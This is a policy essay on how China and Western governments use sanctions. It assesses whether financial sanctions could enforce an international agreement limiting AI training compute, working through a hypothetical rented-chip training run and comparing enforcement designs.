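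Many of the early targets of China's sanctions were American arms makers that had sold weapons to Taiwan. Freezing their property did little because they kept almost none in China. Beijing has less power through the yuan than Washington has through the dollar, because foreigners can usually avoid using the yuan. Even Chinese banks fear losing access to dollars. After the United States sanctioned Hong Kong's leader, Carrie Lam, in 2020, she said she kept piles of cash at home because she had no bank account.

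China has much more power over manufacturers. In October 2024 it sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio, which depended on a battery supplier in China, and the company had to ration customers to one battery per drone. To find this vulnerability, officials only needed to know where Skydio bought its parts, which they could learn from Chinese factories and customs records.

Rare earths gave Beijing the same power over whole industries. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. The next month Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. In October the Commerce Ministry said it would also require licences for some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, a rule similar to the American ones on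 foreign-made chips. Beijing suspended the October measures weeks later in its truce with Washington.

Controls on goods have drawbacks, though. A factory can stockpile six months' supply of magnets, which it can't do with access to a bank. High prices and fear of the next cut-off also encourage other countries to open mines and refineries, and Chinese exporters lose sales in the meantime. The controls may also hurt companies that have no influence over the government Beijing wants to pressure.

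### How China answered the United States in 2026

China's Commerce Ministry issued its first order under its blocking rules on 2 May 2026, after OFAC had sanctioned five Chinese refineries over Iranian oil. The order forbids everyone in China, including foreign nationals and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, to comply with those sanctions, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

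An insurer in Shanghai with an American parent now breaks Chinese law if it drops one of the refineries as a customer, but its parent may break American law if the insurer keeps the refinery. Squire Patton Boggs' *China issues its first blocking order* (2026) suggests asking the Commerce Ministry for an exemption or OFAC for a licence. The insurer also risks a lawsuit, since a maritime court in Nanjing has already handled a damages case under the 2021 law.

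The order may mainly help private refiners, which have less need of it. Fortune (2026) reports that they typically depend less on American finance than the large state refiners do, and that banks can pay in yuan, which American officials have more trouble seeing. But the largest private refiners have close links with state-owned banks, which have far more to lose in New York. A better test of the order would be whether the ministry punishes one of those banks for refusing to serve a sanctioned refinery.

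China's first use of the April regulations was against Europe. On 15 May its Justice Ministry declared that an EU subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, was an improper use of foreign jurisdiction.

China's responses to later American measures ranged from protests to new rules. In July, when Washington threatened to sanction Chinese AI developers over distillation, the Commerce Ministry called the threat a typical form of "AI hegemony" (Arain, 2026). In August, China announced countermeasures against six American entities (Beijing Review, *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities*, 2026).

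On 26 October, a week after the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other companies, the ministry published draft rules on Chinese trade secrets. The rules would let the ministry ban a foreign company from trading with or investing in China if an investigation found that the company had infringed Chinese trade secrets and threatened national interests. Steptoe notes that the ministry could lift the measures if the company stopped the infringement or paid compensation. These terms for removal are clearer than those of many American listings, but the ministry would both investigate and decide each case.

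China was more cautious in November, evidently because it valued the truce more than an immediate penalty. On the 7th the ministry protested against American sanctions on two Chinese companies over Cuba and said it reserved the right to act, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026). Two days later it suspended measures against American companies for another two months, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported. The measures covered 11 companies on the unreliable entity list, including Skydio, and 16 on an export control list.

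American negotiators were still pressing China that week to keep its promises on rare-earth supplies. The April 2025 licence requirement remained in force, so Chinese officials could slow exports by taking longer over applications, without announcing a new sanction. A foreign buyer would find it hard to tell whether a delay was meant as pressure or the licensing office was overloaded.

### What hiring can build and what it cannot

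A government with money could copy much of OFSI within a few years by hiring investigators, licensing officers and lawyers and publishing a list that banks' software can read. OFSI roughly tripled its staff in under two years, but new investigators have to learn the work and hard cases are slow, so its largest fine over the 2022 payments did not come until 2026. Changing the law can take as long as hiring. Two years after the EU's criminal directive came into force, several countries still had no law that satisfied the Commission.

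A new sanctions office can hire staff faster than it can build up good evidence. It can buy shipping data and company records immediately, but foreign agencies will share secrets only once they trust it. OFSI signed its first formal information-sharing agreement with a foreign partner, the US Treasury, in 2024–25, eight years after it opened.

Hiring more sanctions staff cannot make foreigners need a country's currency. The United Kingdom could freeze £37 billion because Russians and Libyans had already put money within reach of British law, and the sanctions made other investors more likely to choose Dubai. The euro is the dollar's nearest rival, yet the EU could not keep its own companies in Iran. China wrote most of its sanctions laws in about five years, but its control of rare earth supplies took decades of investment in refining. Other countries can weaken that control by building refineries,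 and their companies that buy rare earths now have a strong reason to pay for them.

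## What it would take to enforce an AI agreement through finance

So far, the United States and China have not agreed on any limit to AI development that sanctions could enforce. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These terms include no penalties. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

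Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and probably some technical staff.

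Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said that week he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

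### What researchers and legislators have drafted

Researchers have worked mostly on how to detect cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys ways for one government to check that another is keeping its promises, but leaves enforcement outside its scope. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar propose in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the United States seek international agreements against AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across many fields, and use tools such as export controls to prevent such AI abroad. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both versions of the bill are in committee.

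*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. The institute wants a long halt to the development of superintelligence, and the treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides by consensus. If the council determines that a country has broken the rules, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or "call for sanctions". It could also recommend "protective actions", including cyberattacks and air strikes, but sanctions should come first except in emergencies.

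Someone still has to freeze the accounts after a call for sanctions. The table lists what that would require and how much of it the draft provides.

| Function | What it has to produce | In the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Defined violation | A rule that inspectors and judges can apply | A number of operations and a method of counting them |
| Accepted finding | A conclusion that other governments will act on | A decision by the United States and China together |
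| Attribution | The legal name of a company or person | Findings concern countries |
| Shareable evidence | A file that foreign officials and judges can read | All information goes to the two council members; others depend on what these release |
| List | Names and identifying details for banks' software | None |
| Duty on banks | A law in each country that requires a freeze | Left to each country |
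| Licences | Permission for payments that should continue | None |
| Appeals | Someone independent who can overturn a listing | Countries can complain to the council; listed companies have no route |
| Removal | Conditions for getting off the list | Conditions for ending protective actions, but not sanctions |
| Staff | People to do all of this | Technical, legal and finance divisions, but none for sanctions |

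The definition is the best-developed part. For example, the draft counts every operation in full even if a developer uses less precise arithmetic. But the limit cannot stay fixed, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, according to a trend Scher and colleagues cite. A system that takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations this year might take 10²⁴ next year, which the ban would allow. They therefore let the head of the technical body change the limit immediately for thirty days when delay would be dangerous. This makes sense for safety but complicates sanctions, since a company could begin a lawful training run on Monday and be in breach on Tuesday. Developers would need time to stop before anyone could fairly put them on a sanctions list.

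The bigger gap is attribution. The draft makes each country responsible for whatever happens on its territory, but if Malaysia failed to prevent a training run, a bank could not screen payments for that failure.

### A five-week run on rented chips

Suppose Turkey, Singapore and Malaysia have joined an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ operations. An AI developer in Istanbul owns 60 percent of a company in Singapore, which rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a data centre in Malaysia. Each chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, and we assume it performs half that many in practice. In 35 days the chips perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit. This is somewhat less than Scher and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. At an invented price of $3 per chip per hour, the rent is about $5 million.

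Renting chips abroad is a realistic way to get computing power. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

**Detecting the run.** Inspectors have to find out how many operations the chips performed and whether they were training a model. The developer knows both. The data centre's operator knows how many chips it rented out, for how long and how much power they used, but the customer could have used them to run an existing model, which the agreement allows. Inspectors could find out from the machines' logs. Under the draft treaty, Malaysia would have 24 hours to let inspectors in after the council ordered an inspection. Guards can watch the gates during that time, but the developer could delete the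 logs remotely from Istanbul.

**Finding the company behind it.** The rental contract names the Singapore company, and the company register shows who owns it, unless the developer used a nominee. The data centre may also have checked who owns it. Under a Commerce Department rule of 19 November 2026, companies that export advanced AI chips must be able to produce the foreign data centre's checks on who owns its customers, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). But the rule is aimed at customers from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and its licence requirement starts when a data centre gives them the computing power of about 760 H100s. Turkey is not one of those countries, so an AI agreement would have to extend the checks to all customers.

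A bank would struggle to spot a payment that breaks an AI agreement. Suppose a New York bank sees a Singapore company pay a Malaysian one for cloud services. The bank can't tell how many computing operations the money buys, and a lawful customer's payment would look the same. It might notice that a new company with no products is spending millions on computing, if someone has told it to look for that. Otherwise it can do little until someone gives it a name to look for.

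Proving the case to other governments and courts requires evidence that can be shared with them. An intercepted message in which the developer's managers discuss evading the limit would be strong evidence, but the agency that intercepted it may refuse to show it to Turkish officials or a European judge. Logs that inspectors from several countries copied together would be much easier to share. An engineer who reports the run could explain what the logs mean, and the draft treaty offers such people asylum.

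The United States would probably need a new executive order to impose these sanctions, because its AI-related sanctions have so far rested on other grounds, such as the theft of trade secrets. OFAC should list the Istanbul developer, which would also block the Singapore company because the developer owns 60 percent of it. If OFAC listed only the Singapore company, the developer could rent chips through another subsidiary the next day.

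By now the data centre probably has its $5 million. The listing would freeze later payments, such as customers' fees, new investment and rent for other servers. It would miss payments in a currency that no participating bank handles, and payments through a reseller whose link to the developer nobody has noticed.

A hospital in Ankara may depend on one of a sanctioned developer's older, lawful models, so somebody has to decide whether to license its payments. The developer will also ask what it must do to get off the list. Promising to stop is not enough, because it already has the prohibited model, which may fit on a single hard drive. It could delete the model in front of inspectors and keep a copy. A better condition for removal would be one that inspectors can keep checking, such as permanent monitoring of the developer's chips, with immediate relisting if the model reappears.

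### Forty people and the thousands behind them

OFAC's published figures allow a rough estimate of the staff a small regime would need, but its assumptions could easily be wrong. OFAC had 62 authorised posts for investigators in October 2019. It added 880 names to its lists in 2017 and about 1,300 in 2025. That gives between 14 and 21 names per post each year, though the number of posts is from a different year than either count of names.

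Suppose an AI regime adds 40 names a year. At 20 names per investigator, it needs two investigators. AI cases would probably take longer, because investigators have to establish what happened inside a computer and have no earlier cases to build on. If each name takes five times as much work, the regime needs ten investigators. The table includes other staff in the same proportions as at OFAC.

| Job | OFAC posts per investigator post | Staff at OFAC's pace | Staff if cases take five times as long |
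|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Licensing | 0.40 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Enforcement | 0.29 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Policy | 0.24 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Compliance | 0.23 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| All other posts | 2.02 | 4.0 | 20.2 |
| Total | 4.18 | 8.4 | 41.8 |

An office of eight would be fragile because it would have only two investigators and would lose half of them whenever one fell ill. A staff of 42 would cost about $8.7 million a year at TFI's average of $207,000 per post. If 21 percent of posts stayed vacant, as at OFAC in 2019, the office would need 53 posts to have 42 people at work.

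The number is small because it leaves out most of the labour. American banks and other financial firms file 4.8 million suspicious activity reports a year. If each takes two hours (an invented figure), they occupy about 4,800 full-time staff. Most of those reports have nothing to do with sanctions, but the estimate also leaves out the people who screen payments. Screening for forty more names would add little to the banks' costs, because they already have the software and the staff. A new regime could rely on that software and staff only if its members' laws cover the banks that matter.

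Data centres would have to do similar work on their customers, with much less practice. Intelligence agencies would have to find the hidden projects, because Scher and colleagues give their treaty body no spies of its own and say that doing so would be unprecedented. They also want officials to interview AI researchers, of whom they estimate there are around 5,000 at leading companies. Interviewing each researcher once a year would mean 20 interviews every working day, and the 42 do not include staff for this or the other tasks.

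### Three ways to divide the work

The United States could run the regime alone, a coalition could publish matching national lists, or a treaty body could make the findings and leave the sanctions to its members.

| | American regime | Coalition with matching lists | Treaty body and national sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds a violation | US agencies | Each government, after sharing evidence | International inspectors and a board |
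| Who lists the company | OFAC or the State Department | Every member, under its own law | Every member, within an agreed time |
| Evidence | Can stay largely secret | Must satisfy the strictest member's courts | Must satisfy the board and members' courts |
| Reach | Dollar payments and US persons | Dollars, euros, pounds and members' companies | All members' banks, perhaps including China's |
| Likely start | Weeks after a new executive order | Months, if members already cooperate | Years |
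| Most likely failure | Washington trades a sanction away or spares a friend | One member delays, and the money moves there | Members block a finding or ignore it |

Washington could handle the Istanbul case with staff it already has. Treasury also has influence over chips. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that it directed the Commerce Department's November rule together with the National Security Council. But a president who can impose a sanction alone can also trade it for something unrelated. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump said in Shenzhen he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". If a president could drop an AI listing in return for soybean purchases, other governments would have little reason to think the listing was ever about safety.

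A coalition would be harder to buy off, because each member would have to agree to drop the listing. It would also need more preparation. Members should publish a name at the same hour, since a developer that saw its name on one list could empty its accounts elsewhere. They would need a single ownership test, since the American, EU and British ones differ. The evidence would have to stand up in EU courts, so a case that rested on American intercepts might lead only to a US listing.

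China is unlikely to act on a list drawn up by America's allies, so an agreement that includes China needs findings that Chinese inspectors helped make. The draft treaty is meant to provide this, but its consensus rule lets either council member protect a friend. It would work better if a technical board established the facts by majority vote and published the offending company's name with a summary of the evidence. Members would promise in advance to freeze the company's assets within, say, three days, though their courts could overturn the freeze. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could hardly join as a state alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could instead declare itself bound, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

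A treaty body seems the best design for a lasting agreement, but no government could rely on one soon. A coalition could start first, using its own findings until the treaty body exists and then using that body's findings instead.

### When the violator is American or Chinese

Finance would be close to useless against the American government. OFAC will not list a laboratory that the President supports, and foreign banks that tried to cut off a large American company would risk losing their own dollar accounts. Finance would work only a little better against China. OFAC could block a Chinese developer, but if Beijing backed the project, a state bank could lend to it in yuan. Blocking that bank would hurt American banks too, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

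The best reply is that these two governments would keep an agreement mainly because each fears what the other would build without it. Sanctions would instead target companies that neither government protects and countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues similarly expect a coalition led by the two powers to bring in other developers or suppress their work.

That reply is sound, but it concedes a lot, because most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The most important rules for them would be domestic laws, with inspectors checking that each government enforces its own. Such a law could be as severe as the bill from Sanders and Casar, which includes prison terms of up to 20 years. But it would need support that it lacks today. According to The Standard, the Trump administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing before new models are released.

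### When a state pays for the project at home

A government that already has chips and electricity can train a model without making any foreign payments. A run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would cost less than $2 million at the rental price above. The monitoring team estimates that North Korea earned at least $450 million from its workers abroad in 2025, so no plausible sanction would leave it too poor for such a run. A country could also leave the agreement. The draft treaty would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender large groups of chips, but Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed.

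Defenders of sanctions can answer that the state still has to get the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that verification and enforcement should aim to make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. Sanctions cut Russian firms' revenue by a quarter on average after 2014. A similar cut to a developer's revenue would fall far short of that goal, but taking away its chips could achieve it. The draft treaty allows nobody more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and the five-week run in Malaysia would take about 12 years on 16 chips.

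Sanctions could help limit a country's supply of AI chips by punishing the brokers who smuggle them and the banks that handle the brokers' money. This would work fairly well against a country that has few chips and cannot make them, but would do little against one with a large stockpile.

### When training ends before the listing

The run in Malaysia lasts 35 days, but the Commerce Department did not list Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. The draft treaty sets a much faster timetable, giving an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. But a developer with 20,000 chips instead of 2,000 could finish the same run in three and a half days, before the explanation was due.

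The data centre can stop a run that fast by switching off the customer's access, but no bank can. An agreement could require the data centre to do this as soon as inspectors ask. It could also set the point at which a run becomes an offence earlier. The draft treaty requires approval for any run above 10²² operations, which 2,000 chips reach in under three hours, so an unapproved run would violate the treaty long before it became dangerous.

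A sanctions listing would come later, and its purpose would be to deter. A developer that spends $5 million on an illegal model usually hopes to sell access to it or attract investors, and the threat of losing both could stop it from starting. Developers would have to believe that inspectors will find the training run and that members will act, so the first few cases would matter a lot. A listing would not deter a government that wants the model for its own use. If a developer published the model for anyone to download, a listing could punish the company but could not recover the copies.
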